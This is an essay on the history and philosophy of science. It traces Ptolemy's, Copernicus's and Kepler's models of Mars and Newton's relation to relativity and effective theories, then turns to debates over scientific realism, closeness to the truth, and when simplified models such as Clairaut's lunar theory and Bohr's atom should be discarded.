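Ptolemy did worse with the Moon. His model predicts its direction reasonably well but not its distance, which it makes vary by a factor of about two over a month. The Moon should then look about twice as wide at some times as at others, but its apparent width varies by only about 14%, a discrepancy anyone could have seen without instruments.

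### From Kepler's model back to Ptolemy's

Díez and colleagues convert Kepler's model of Mars into Ptolemy's by making one change at a time, so they can tell which changes affect the predictions.

| Change | Does Mars's predicted position in the sky change? |
| --- | --- |
| For Mars, replace equal areas with an equant at the empty focus | Yes |
| Replace the ellipse of Mars with a circle | Yes |
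| Make both changes to the Earth's orbit | Yes |
| Hold the Earth still and let the Sun circle it, carrying the orbit of Mars along | No |
| Redraw the two motions as a deferent and an epicycle | No |
| Treat the epicycle's centre as its centre of uniform motion, and adjust the deferent to match | Yes |

Removing the equal-area law causes nearly all of the 7.5-arcminute error in direction from the Sun. Changing the ellipse to a circle mainly affects the distance, which can shift Mars's apparent position from the Earth by about a quarter of a degree. The same two changes matter much less for the Earth, whose eccentricity is only 0.017, and shift its direction from the Sun by about a quarter of an arcminute.

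The last change in the table reflects something Ptolemy missed. The Earth's orbit is itself off-centre, so an epicycle that represents it should have its own equant. Ptolemy had Mars go round its epicycle at a constant speed, and later astronomers kept this simplification.

Of all the steps in the conversion, holding the Earth still most changes the account of what moves, but it doesn't change where Mars appears. No one could therefore tell by measuring the planet's direction whether the Earth or the Sun was moving. Díez and colleagues use the conversion to challenge a form of scientific realism, but what it shows about the predictions doesn't depend on that argument.

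### What Copernicus kept

Nicolaus Copernicus set the Earth in motion in *De revolutionibus* (1543) but kept most of Ptolemy's geometry, including circles with proportions close to Ptolemy's. He objected to the equant because a planet following it doesn't move uniformly round the centre of any circle, so in his model of an outer planet he replaced it with a small additional epicycle. The centre of the main circle lies 1.5e from the centre of the Earth's orbit, and the epicycle has a radius of e/2. Seen from the centre of the Earth's orbit, this arrangement also gives M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M, so it is no more accurate than the equant to second order in e.

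Copernicus also had the Earth move at constant speed on its off-centre circle. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, traces this to the uniform motion on Ptolemy's epicycles, which became the Earth's orbit when Copernicus rearranged the system.

Copernicus's arrangement linked the sizes of the planets' orbits. Every outer planet's epicycle became the same circle, the Earth's orbit, whose radius gives a common unit for the whole system. If the radii of Mars's epicycle and deferent are in the ratio 39.5 to 60, Mars must be 60/39.5, or 1.52, times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. With all the distances in one unit, Copernicus could see that planets further from the Sun take longer to go round it. Gingerich considers this harmony one of Copernicus's main reasons for preferring the new arrangement.

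Before Copernicus, Islamic astronomers had tried to replace the equant with uniform circular motions. Jamil Ragep describes their devices in *Copernicus and His Islamic Predecessors*. One is the "Tusi couple", named after the thirteenth-century astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi. In it, a circle rolls inside another twice its size, so a point on the smaller circle moves back and forth along a straight line. Copernicus also used this device. Nikfahm-Khubravan and Ragep (2019) point out that Copernicus's model of Mercury is virtually identical geometrically to that of Ibn al-Shatir, who died in Damascus around 1375.

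Historians disagree about whether Copernicus learned of these models or reinvented them. He named five Islamic authors, but the latest of them lived in the twelfth century, before any of these models existed. No one has found a Latin translation of Ibn al-Shatir's work that Copernicus could have read. Nikfahm-Khubravan and Ragep nevertheless argue that he had the models. In *Copernicus and Maragha*, Blasjo (2023) finds the case for influence unconvincing. In earlier articles, he argued that two astronomers who set out to remove the equant with uniform circles might naturally reach the same solution.

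Independent invention is plausible for the Tusi couple, which is simple enough to invent more than once, but less plausible for the complicated model of Mercury. In an earlier work, Copernicus gave a version of that model that was unworkable in many ways, and some historians think he had borrowed something he did not yet understand. The evidence seems to favour borrowing, though the route is unknown. Either way, these devices concern the equant. Copernicus did not get the Earth's motion from Ibn al-Shatir's models, because they kept the Earth at the centre.

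Copernicus's model did not produce much better predictions than Ptolemy's. In August 1593 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe measured the position of Mars and compared it with two sets of tables. The older Alfonsine Tables, which rested on Ptolemy's model, placed Mars 5.3 degrees too far east, and the tables based on Copernicus's model placed it 4.1 degrees too far west.

### The story of ever more epicycles

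*Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System* counts only 12 circles for the Sun and the five planets in Ptolemy's geocentric scheme, and calls the claim that it needed an absurd number a myth. The Alfonsine Tables, which Christian and Jewish astronomers compiled in thirteenth-century Spain, still used essentially the same scheme, with one main epicycle for each planet. In the popular account, by contrast, astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system became too complex to survive. Copernicus added small epicycles of his own to avoid the equant, so his system wasn't obviously simpler by number of circles.

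The encyclopedia article *Deferent and epicycle* gives a practical reason to doubt the story. The parts of such a model depend on each other, so a change that improves the fit in one part of the sky tends to worsen it elsewhere.

Carman (2010) explains in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo* that a chain of uniform circular motions is a Fourier series, a sum of regular oscillations. With enough epicycles, it can approximate any continuous, repeating path within a finite region, even a square. Observing a planet's path therefore cannot refute the general claim that some set of epicycles fits it. But Ptolemy specified particular circles and speeds, and Tycho's measurements showed that those were wrong.

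### What Kepler used

Kepler joined Tycho in Prague in 1600 and began working on the orbit of Mars. He took the Sun-centred arrangement from Copernicus, the equant from Ptolemy, and observations from Tycho that were usually accurate to 2 arcminutes or better.

Kepler first tried a circle with an equant, without assuming that the centre lay halfway between the Sun and the equant. He adjusted the model until it fitted four of Tycho's oppositions, a calculation he says he repeated at least seventy times. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) follows his steps. With the circle's radius as 1, the Sun was 0.11332 from the centre and the equant was 0.07232 from it on the other side. This model gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes at every opposition he checked.

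Kepler's model succeeded because its ratio of the Sun-to-centre distance to the centre-to-equant distance, about 4.7 to 3, was close to the ideal 5 to 3. If the two distances are 5e/4 and 3e/4, the coefficient of e² sin 2M is 5/4, as in the ellipse.

But the model gets the distances wrong. When Kepler worked out the distance of Mars from its height above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit, he found that the Sun should be between 0.080 and 0.099 from the centre, not the model's 0.113. Ptolemy's method of putting the centre halfway between the Sun and the equant gives 0.093, which falls inside that range. It gave better distances than Kepler's uneven division but worse directions, and no circle with an equant could get both right.

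Kepler called the model his "vicarious", or substitute, hypothesis. He rejected it as an account of the orbit but kept using it to calculate the direction of Mars from the Sun, knowing which of its results he could trust and how far.

Rushkin suggests that Ptolemy could have improved his model substantially by dividing the distance between the Earth and the equant 5 to 3 instead of equally, and that this might have delayed the discovery of elliptical orbits by decades. He leaves planetary distances out of the comparison because Ptolemy couldn't measure them. However, the distance of the epicycle's centre affects where the planet appears in the sky. Near perihelion, the 5 to 3 division puts Mars too close to the Sun by about 2% of its average distance, which can shift its position in our sky by about two degrees. Ptolemy's equal division was probably the better choice for his purpose.

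Kepler next corrected the Earth's orbit. Mars returns to the same place in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is about 43 days short of completing two circuits. Observations 687 days apart show Mars at the same place from two different positions of the Earth. Kepler combined several of these observations with directions from the substitute hypothesis to plot the Earth's path. He found that the Sun was only half as far from the centre of the Earth's orbit as Copernicus had thought, and that the Earth's speed varies. This in effect gave the Earth an equant, like those Ptolemy had used for the other planets.

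Gingerich says this correction reduced the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree. He attributes all of the 1593 error to the misplaced orbit of the Earth, which seems doubtful. Kepler's correction moves the Earth by at most about 0.017 of its distance from the Sun. Mars was then about 0.37 of that distance from the Earth, so the correction would change its direction by at most 2.6 degrees. The two sets of tables also erred in opposite directions, although both treated the Earth's orbit in much the same way. Poor values for the motion of Mars must have caused part of the error, and with better values a Ptolemaic model could have stayed within about a degree.

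A discrepancy of 8 arcminutes remained. Kepler remarked, according to the website Kepler's Discovery, that Ptolemy had not claimed to observe more finely than 10 arcminutes. Tycho's observations were too precise for Kepler to dismiss the difference, so he gave up the circular orbit. According to *Kepler's Model of the Solar System*, he might well have settled for a perfected version of Ptolemy's model if Tycho's data had been slightly worse or the orbit of Mars slightly rounder. For Jupiter, the same formula gives a difference of only about 2 arcminutes.

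Kepler wanted a physical cause as well as a fit to the data. Gingerich reports that several ovals would have fitted equally well, and that the astronomer David Fabricius matched the observations with a combination of circles. Kepler preferred the ellipse because the Sun lies at one focus. His physics was wrong, since he had no concept of inertia and thought something had to keep pushing the planets along. But looking for a cause in the Sun led him to a better description than he had reached through geometry alone.

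### The evidence that the Earth moves

Kepler knew that more accurate planetary positions could not show whether the Earth or the Sun moved. *Kepler's Discovery* quotes him as writing that the Ptolemaic, Copernican and Tychonic arrangements were "for practical purposes equivalent within a hair's breadth". In Tycho's arrangement, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth.

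Tycho had tried to decide between the systems by measuring the distance to Mars. Ptolemy's followers placed Mars always further away than the Sun, while in the other two systems it can come to about half the Sun's distance. A nearby planet should shift slightly against the stars between evening and morning, as the observer's viewpoint changes. Tycho thought in 1587 that he had found this shift, but his result came from a faulty correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere. The real shift is less than one arcminute. He had expected a much larger one because astronomers of the time believed the Sun was about 20 times closer than it is.

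The telescope allowed a decisive test using Venus. Ptolemy placed Venus nearer than the Sun, with the centre of its epicycle always roughly in the Sun's direction. An observer on Earth would then always see less than half of its lit side. If the whole epicycle lay beyond the Sun, the observer would always see more than half. In late 1610, Galileo Galilei saw Venus change from a small, nearly full disc to a half disc and then a large, thin crescent. Venus must therefore pass both behind the Sun and in front of it.

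The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement of the planet but were consistent with Tycho's. A defender of Ptolemy could make Venus go round the Sun and still keep the Earth at rest, but that meant adopting part of Tycho's system. Isaac Newton's mechanics later gave a strong reason to reject Tycho's system as well. Two bodies that attract each other move round their common centre of mass. The Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so their common centre lies only about 450 kilometres from the Sun's centre, deep inside it.

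Direct evidence that the Earth moves came in 1729, when James Bradley reported that stars appear to shift by up to about 20 arcseconds over the year. The Earth travels at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so an astronomer has to tilt a telescope slightly in the direction of travel, much as someone running through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forwards. This effect, aberration, has the same maximum for near and distant stars.

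Nearby stars should show an annual shift, called parallax, because we see them from different sides of the Earth's orbit. Tycho Brahe found no such shift and took this as evidence against a moving Earth, but the stars were too far away for his instruments to detect it. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel published a reliable measurement for the star 61 Cygni, about a third of an arcsecond.

A model with a stationary Earth could still reproduce parallax if every star copied the Sun's annual motion. To reproduce aberration, each star would need a second annual motion, three months out of step with the first and larger for more distant stars, so that the angle stayed the same at any distance. The model would not explain why every star moves on a one-year cycle. If the Earth moves, its changing position explains parallax and its speed explains aberration.

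### Earth-centred coordinates today

Astronomers still list star positions on an imaginary sphere around the Earth, and sailors navigate by the same sphere. Calculations of sunrise treat the Sun as moving across the sky. Engineers calculate the orbits of navigation satellites in coordinates centred on the Earth, because the satellites and the Earth fall towards the Sun together. For a satellite 26,600 kilometres from the Earth's centre, the difference between the Sun's pull on it and on the Earth is only about four millionths of the Earth's own pull on the satellite. Engineers can leave this difference out of rough calculations and add it as a correction in precise ones.

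Fitzpatrick calls it a "non-issue" that Ptolemy's model is centred on the Earth, since the Earth is at rest in its own frame of reference. This is right about describing directions, as the conversion from Kepler's model confirms. But geocentric astronomers also claimed that the Earth doesn't move, and using the Earth as the origin of coordinates doesn't imply that.

Considering the forces makes the difference clear. In coordinates that follow the Earth round the Sun, Mars and every distant star share an extra acceleration of about 0.006 metres per second squared, whose direction turns through a full circle each year. This is the Earth's own acceleration towards the Sun with the direction reversed, and no force on the stars produces it.

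Astronomers who need precise positions calculate the planets' orbits in coordinates centred on the solar system's centre of mass. To point a telescope at Mars, they then subtract the Earth's position from that of Mars. The same subtraction turns the Earth's orbit into Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars.

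## Whether a replaced theory survives in its successor

Newton's mechanics is closer to its successor than Ptolemy's astronomy is to Kepler's, because physicists can derive it from Einstein's theories as a limit. In Newton's theory, a body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv. In special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, the momentum is

mv/√(1 − v²/c²) = mv(1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ + …),

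where c is the speed of light. At low speeds, every term after the first is tiny.

| Speed | Einstein's momentum is higher than Newton's by |
| --- | --- |
| Airliner (250 m/s) | 0.3 parts in a trillion |
| Earth in its orbit (30 km/s) | 5 parts in a billion |
| One-tenth of the speed of light | 0.5% |
| Half the speed of light | 15% |
| Nine-tenths of the speed of light | 129% |

Someone who can accept a 1% error can therefore use Newton's formula up to about 42,000 kilometres per second.

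Newton's law of gravity is a limiting case of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. It is a close approximation where gravity is weak and steady and bodies move slowly. At a distance r from a mass M, the relative error is roughly GM/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. This is about one part in 100 million at the Earth's distance from the Sun, but about a fifth at the surface of a neutron star.

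The low-speed limit of relativity recovers Newton's numbers but not all of his beliefs. He assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who observes them. In relativity, it depends on the observer's motion, even at walking pace. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Smith quotes in *Closing the Loop*, distinguishes the "hard" part of a theory, mainly its equations, from the "soft" part, the picture of reality that people use to explain why the equations work. He thinks only the soft part changes once a theory is mature.

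### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion moves slowly round the Sun. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the pull of the other planets, calculated from Newton's theory, was too small to account for this motion. In modern figures, the perihelion moves about 574 arcseconds per century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, which leaves about 43.

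Astronomers looked for an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Others considered changing Newton's law so that gravity weakens with a power of distance slightly greater than 2. A power of 2.00000016 would have been enough, but by the early twentieth century Ernest Brown's work on the Moon's orbit had ruled out any departure from 2 larger than about 0.00000004.

In general relativity, the perihelion of a single planet moves forward in each orbit by an angle of

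6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, a the planet's average distance from the Sun (half the length of its orbit) and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds.

Park, Folkner and colleagues (2017), in *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, used radio signals from a spacecraft orbiting Mercury to measure the precession more precisely. To find each planet's contribution, they set its mass to zero in a computer model of the solar system and calculated how much the precession changed. Their total is slightly higher than the older one.

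| Cause | Arcseconds per century |
| --- | --- |
| Venus | 277.4 |
| Jupiter | 154.0 |
| Earth and Moon | 90.9 |
| Saturn | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.5 |
| Other bodies and the Sun's flattening | 0.2 |
| General relativity | 43.0 |
| Total | 575.3 |

Einstein compared his 43 arcseconds with what astronomers had left over after using Newton's theory to calculate the planets' share, which he did not recalculate from his own theory. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objects to this in *Against Method*, first published in 1975. He points out that the derivation combines Newton's theory with a solution of Einstein's equations for an imaginary universe that contains only one central mass. Physicists defend the combination as an approximation to the full theory. To show that it is one, Feyerabend says, they would have to calculate the motions of all the planets from relativity, drop whatever is too small to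 observe, and find that Newton's calculation plus Einstein's correction remains. Nobody could do that calculation, so he calls the approximations "ad hoc" and says they conceal difficulties in the theory.

Physicists have now largely met this demand with "post-Newtonian" equations, which describe any number of bodies and include all relativistic corrections of order v²/c². Einstein, Leopold Infeld and Banesh Hoffmann published equations of this kind in 1938. Will (2018) used them in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance* to calculate the effects missed by treating the planets' pull and relativity separately. These effects add about 0.0002 arcseconds per century. The uncertainty in Park and colleagues' total is about seven times as large.

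In a note to a later edition, Feyerabend grants that the post-Newtonian equations satisfy most of his demands, and adds that scientists had argued well without them. They could do so because they could estimate the error without a full solution. Relativity should change the planets' pull by a fraction of about GM/rc², roughly a ten-millionth, and a ten-millionth of 531 arcseconds is far too small to matter. Feyerabend was right that Einstein had not derived the whole motion from relativity. But "ad hoc" suggests that physicists chose the approximation to get the right answer, and this estimate doesn't depend on the answer.

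Smith argues that the 43 arcseconds per century left unexplained in Mercury's orbit were evidence against Newton's theory and also for it within a restricted range. If the Newtonian figure for the other planets' effect on Mercury had been off by even 5 arcseconds, Einstein's result would not have filled the gap. Relativity has since also accounted for smaller discrepancies in the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. Smith thinks the most durable product of Newtonian research is its long list of details that affect orbits, such as Neptune's pull on Uranus. In relativity, each detail still makes the same difference, to within the accuracy of the observations that revealed it.

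The historian Thomas Kuhn emphasised how much scientists' concepts and standards change in a scientific revolution. *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2007) replies that Newton's own method supports the move to Einstein's theory. Newton wanted observations to agree with a theory's predictions and also to measure its quantities accurately.

### Effective theories

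Before astronomers found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, they couldn't tell where Newton's theory would fail, since they had tested it only in the weak gravity of the solar system. Physicists can sometimes estimate in advance where a theory will fail if it is an "effective theory", which is meant to describe only events below a certain energy.

In 1933 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. He treated the four particles as meeting at a single point. According to the electroweak theory, which physicists developed in the 1960s, a heavy particle called the W carries the interaction from one place to another. If E is the energy transferred and M is the W's mass expressed as an energy, the strength of the interaction is roughly proportional to

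1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²)(1 + E²/M² + …).

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term, so its relative error is about (E/M)², where M is 80.4 GeV (80.4 billion electronvolts).

| Process | Energy | Approximate error from leaving out the W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutron decay | 0.0013 GeV | 3 parts in 10 billion |
| Muon decay | 0.106 GeV | 2 parts in a million |
| Tau decay | 1.78 GeV | 5 parts in 10,000 |
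| Energy transfer of 10 GeV | 10 GeV | 1.5% |
| Energy transfer near 80 GeV | 80 GeV | The theory fails |

The muon and the tau are heavier relatives of the electron. In Fermi's theory, the rate at which a muon decays into an electron and two neutrinos is proportional to the fifth power of its mass. A tau is 16.8 times as heavy as a muon and decays in the same way about 18% of the time. Combined with the muon's lifetime of 2.2 millionths of a second, these figures imply a tau lifetime of about 2.91 × 10⁻¹³ seconds, and the measured value is 2.90 × 10⁻¹³ seconds.

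Physicists could tell from Fermi's theory itself that it had a limit, before they knew about the W boson. The theory makes certain collisions more likely as their energy rises, and at several hundred GeV it gives probabilities greater than one, so new physics had to appear at some lower energy. Experimenters found the W boson below that limit in 1983. Nothing in the ideal gas law similarly shows that it fails at high pressures.

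In *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, King (2025) argues that Fermi's theory explains muon decay by standing in for the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, which includes the electroweak theory. King calls the removal of irrelevant details abstraction, and holds that the simpler theory it produces still explains whatever the fuller theory explains, provided the result can still be derived. But Fermi's theory puts the interaction at a single point, which is false, not just incomplete. In fact, the W boson's influence reaches about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/340 of a proton's radius, which is too short to matter in muon decay.

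King's argument doesn't cover effective theories whose successor is unknown. Physicists searching for new particles add small terms to the Standard Model to represent the particles' possible effects. The kind they usually study includes 2,499 terms, and there is no established deeper theory from which these could derive an explanation. Fermi's theory of beta decay was in the same position until the 1960s. King allows that a theory might explain in some other way. It seems better to say that Fermi's theory explained beta decay all along, and that the electroweak theory later showed why it could.

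The Standard Model may itself be only an effective theory. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) discusses the possibility of a "bottomless tower" of theories, each the low-energy limit of another and none fundamental. This would not trouble someone who only wants to predict experiments, but many realists expect a lowest level on which everything else depends. If there is no such level, a theory can survive at most as a limit of another, though it would still be accurate within its range.

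### Whether success is evidence of truth

Newton's and Fermi's theories succeeded because their successors agree with them within a certain range. Scientific realists want to explain the success of today's best theories, which don't yet have successors. Their main argument, the "no-miracles" argument, is that a theory far from the truth would hardly ever make precise and surprising predictions that turned out to be right. *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai 2021) gives an example from quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. Its prediction for a small part of the electron's magnetism agreed with experiment to about 4 parts in 100 million. The philosopher John Wright calculated that a false theory would have about a 5 in 100 million chance of doing so well by luck.

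The argument applies best to novel predictions, meaning results that the theorist did not use to build the theory. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, note that the 43 arcseconds were not strictly a prediction, since astronomers already knew about them. Einstein had also used them to test his ideas, and he gave up an earlier version of his theory partly because it yielded only about 18 arcseconds. A better example is his prediction that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian calculation implies, because nobody measured the effect until 1919.

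Wright's figure is calculated as if a false theory were a random guess, but rival theories often reduce to the same older theory. In the 1960s Robert Dicke and others defended a rival to Einstein's theory of gravity. Both theories reduce to Newton's when gravity is weak, so two centuries of successful planetary predictions would have supported Dicke's as much as Einstein's. Such successes are better evidence for what the rivals share than for any one of them.

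In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan attacked the no-miracles argument with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now consider false, including the caloric and ether theories. The list can support a "pessimistic induction", which concludes that today's successful theories will probably prove false because past ones often have. Timothy Lyons uses the list more directly, as counterexamples to the claim that success requires truth.

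Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos answered in the 1990s that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced that success. Psillos's examples include Pierre-Simon Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound. Newton's formula, the square root of pressure divided by density, gives 280 metres per second in air at 0 °C, but the true speed is 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air becomes hotter and resists compression more. This multiplies the speed by √1.4, which gives 331. Laplace believed that heat was a fluid, but his calculation required only that the heat not have time to escape.

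Alai proposes a test for what is essential. If a weaker part of a hypothesis is enough to derive the prediction, the prediction's success supports only that part. Suppose Newton had claimed that every body contains a demigod, and that the demigods attract one another with a force of Gm₁m₂/r². His predictions would have been the same, but their success would have given no reason to believe in demigods. Peter Vickers says something similar about Bohr's prediction of the light from ionised helium. Bohr assumed that the electron follows definite orbits, but the prediction needed only the claim that the electron's energy is limited to certain values, which quantum mechanics kept.

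Realists risk calling parts of a theory essential only after seeing which ones survive. Díez and colleagues insist that realists identify the essential parts without using the later theory, since otherwise no historical case could count against them. Alai doubts that anyone can do this reliably in advance and thinks it unreasonable to expect it. Alai's position protects realism from refutation but makes it much less useful to someone deciding which parts of a current theory to believe. In Laplace's case, at least, a careful contemporary could have seen that the derivation didn't need a fluid.

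### What survived of Ptolemy's theory

Geocentric astronomy comes first on Laudan's list, but philosophers had mostly ignored it. In *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?*, Carman and Díez (2015) argue that Ptolemy made several successful novel predictions from assumptions that later astronomers don't seem to have kept, even approximately.

One example is the brightness of Mars. A planet can appear to move backwards whichever way it goes round its epicycle, but the direction determines whether this happens when it is near the Earth or far away. Ptolemy chose the direction that fitted the changes in Mars's speed. This implied that Mars is nearest, and so brightest, in the middle of its backward motion, which is correct. With his circles, and the Earth 6 units from the centre of the deferent, the distance of Mars at opposition varies between about 14.5 and 26.5 units, a ratio of 1.8, which is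 almost exactly the modern value.

Díez and colleagues add that the naked eye can't detect the variation in brightness between oppositions, so Ptolemy could not have used it to build his model. This seems wrong, because Mars is about five times as bright at its nearest oppositions as at its most distant ones. The prediction may still be novel, since there is no sign that Ptolemy used the variation.

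In their 2022 paper, they argue that too little of Ptolemy's theory survives to explain such successes. Kepler kept many of Ptolemy's numbers but applied them to different things, and converting Kepler's theory into Ptolemy's also changes what circles what.

Structural realists, following John Worrall (1989), say that a theory's structure, such as its equations, is the part that survives. Their standard example is Augustin-Jean Fresnel, who in the 1820s worked out how much light a surface reflects. He thought of light as vibrations in a solid ether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism later gave the same equations, which imply that ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that hits it straight on. Ptolemy's case is harder because his equations and Kepler's look very different. Díez and colleagues conclude that no existing definition of structure covers it and that realists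 must provide one.

The changing distance and direction from the Earth to Mars is perhaps the best candidate for what survives. Both theories calculate it by adding two turning arrows, with the same periods and nearly the same ratio of lengths, and here they describe the same things, the Earth and Mars. Díez and colleagues object that observations already imply the planets' relative positions, so any successful theory would have to keep them. But an observed path across the sky gives only directions. Kepler's substitute hypothesis had the directions nearly right and the distances wrong, so claims about distance go beyond the observed path. The prediction about brightness depends on those claims.

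This answer also passes Alai's test. The claim that the Earth stands still is like the claim about the demigods, because Mars would be just as bright in the middle of its backward motion if the Earth moved. People could have noticed this before Kepler, since Aristarchus had proposed a moving Earth four centuries before Ptolemy. Realists can therefore explain Ptolemy's success, but only the geometry and timing survive, and his success was no evidence that he was right about which bodies move.

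### How wrong a theory is

The science writer Isaac Asimov answered a cruder version of the pessimistic argument in his 1989 essay *The Relativity of Wrong*. A correspondent had told him that every century's scientists are proved wrong, so today's must be wrong too. Asimov replied that wrongness has degrees, and illustrated this with successive models of the Earth, from flat to spherical to slightly flattened. Each correction is much smaller than the last. A sphere with a radius of 6,371 kilometres is 7 kilometres too small at the equator and 14 kilometres too large at the poles, while a slightly flattened sphere is within about 110 metres of sea level everywhere.

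Asimov's ranking is easy to accept because it compares errors in a single quantity. In 1963, Karl Popper tried to define closeness to the truth for whole theories. On his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every true statement that B implies, B implies every false statement that A implies, and the two theories don't imply exactly the same statements. A then has more truth in it than B, or less falsehood, and is no worse in the other respect.

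In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another theory. Suppose a theory A is false and therefore implies some false statement f.

- If A implies a true statement t that B doesn't, then A also implies "t and f". This is false, and B doesn't imply it, because B would then imply t. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
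- If B implies a false statement g that A doesn't, then B also implies "either f is false or g is true". This is true, because f is false. A doesn't imply it, because A implies f and would then imply g as well. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

The theory that the Earth is a perfect sphere implies that someone who keeps heading west will return home, which is true, and that the Earth doesn't bulge at the equator, which is false. Together these make a false statement that the flat-Earth theory doesn't imply. The flat-Earth theory implies that the Earth has an edge, and therefore that it either bulges at the equator or has an edge. This last statement is true, because the Earth does bulge, but the perfect-sphere theory contradicts it. So by Popper's definition, the perfect-sphere theory is no closer to the truth than the flat-Earth theory.

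The proof defeats Popper's definition, but it doesn't show that all false theories are equally wrong. Niiniluoto and others have measured closeness to the truth by similarity instead of by counting consequences, so they have to decide which similarities matter. The Earth's radius is about 6,378 kilometres at the equator and 6,357 at the poles. Suppose one survey puts both figures 10 kilometres too high, while another puts the equatorial radius 4 kilometres too high and the polar radius 4 too low. The second survey is closer on each radius, so a geographer interested in the Earth's size should prefer it. The first has the difference between the radii exactly right, so a geographer interested in how far the Earth bulges should prefer that one.

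Weinberg needs no overall measure because he makes statements about the error itself. Maxwell's equations for electric and magnetic fields are only approximate, since they leave out quantum effects. But Weinberg says it is "precisely true" that their error "can be made as small as one likes" by considering fields that are weak enough and change slowly enough. Similarly, it is exactly true that Newton's formula for momentum is within 1% of Einstein's at any speed below 42,000 kilometres per second. If a later theory replaces Einstein's, physicists will have to check how well Newton's formula matches the new theory, but the comparison with Einstein's will still be correct.

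## When a simplified model should be discarded

Physicists can calculate the error in Newton's formula for momentum because they have Einstein's. Without a better theory, they can only compare a model's predictions with measurements, and a mismatch may come from the model, the calculation or the measurement. Luo and Chua therefore suggest tracking how these mismatches, called residuals, change as scientists refine a model. Residuals that shrink across many kinds of measurement support both the model and the refinements. If the residuals persist or grow, scientists have reason to reject a refinement and eventually the model.

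### The Moon's perigee

The Moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the Earth, moves forward by about 3.04 degrees a month, mainly because of the Sun's pull. Newton's published calculation gave only half that figure. According to *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015), he did not plainly acknowledge the mismatch until the third edition of the *Principia* in 1726.

In the 1740s the mathematicians Leonhard Euler, Alexis Clairaut and Jean d'Alembert all got the same wrong answer about the Moon's motion. Euler knew he had left out some small terms but thought they were far too small to matter, so he concluded that gravity does not exactly follow Newton's inverse-square law. D'Alembert kept the law because it explained other irregularities in the Moon's motion. Clairaut proposed a second force that weakens with the fourth power of distance. *The first-order orbital equation* (2025)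 quotes his explanation that such a force could affect the Moon noticeably and the planets hardly at all.

Clairaut could choose the strength of this force to fit the motion of the Moon's perigee, but the force would then be far too strong at the Earth's surface. To supply the missing motion, it would have to be about 0.4% as strong as the Earth's ordinary pull at the Moon's distance. At the surface, 60 times closer to the Earth's centre, it would be about 15 times as strong as the ordinary pull, yet Newton had already shown that the inverse-square law alone connects the Moon's motion with the fall of a stone.

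In 1749 Clairaut found the missing motion by carrying the original calculation further. In modern notation, the perigee advances each month by a fraction of a full circle equal to

(3/4)m² + (225/32)m³ + (4071/128)m⁴ + …

where m is the length of the month divided by the length of the year, or 0.0748.

| Terms included | Advance per month | Share of the observed advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1.51° | 50% |
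| Two | 2.57° | 84% |
| Three | 2.93° | 96% |
| Four | 3.04° | 100% |

(Later terms add slightly more, and the shape and tilt of the orbits, which this series ignores, take about as much away.)

The second term is 70% as large as the first, because its coefficient is more than nine times as large. Euler's mistake was understandable, since each power of m is about 13 times smaller than the one before, which makes the second term look negligible.

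The longer calculation removed the residual without any new adjustable constant. Euler wrote that astronomers could only now regard the inverse-square law as firmly established. He added that if later calculations disagreed with observations, astronomers should doubt the calculations rather than the theory. That went too far, since no improvement to the Newtonian calculation could remove the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit.

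### The rise and fall of Bohr's atom

Bohr's model of hydrogen also did well at first. From the electron's mass and charge, the speed of light and Planck's constant, Bohr calculated the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of hydrogen's light. The result matched the measured value to three figures.

The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the wavelengths Bohr's model predicted for hydrogen and ionised helium were slightly off. Bohr had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, which made the constant in his formula exactly four times as large for helium as for hydrogen. Allowing the nucleus to move a little changes the ratio to 4.0016 and removes the discrepancy. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (Kragh, 2013) recounts that Fowler then used Bohr's formula to calculate that the hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, give or take 12, which agrees with the modern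 figure of 1,836.15.

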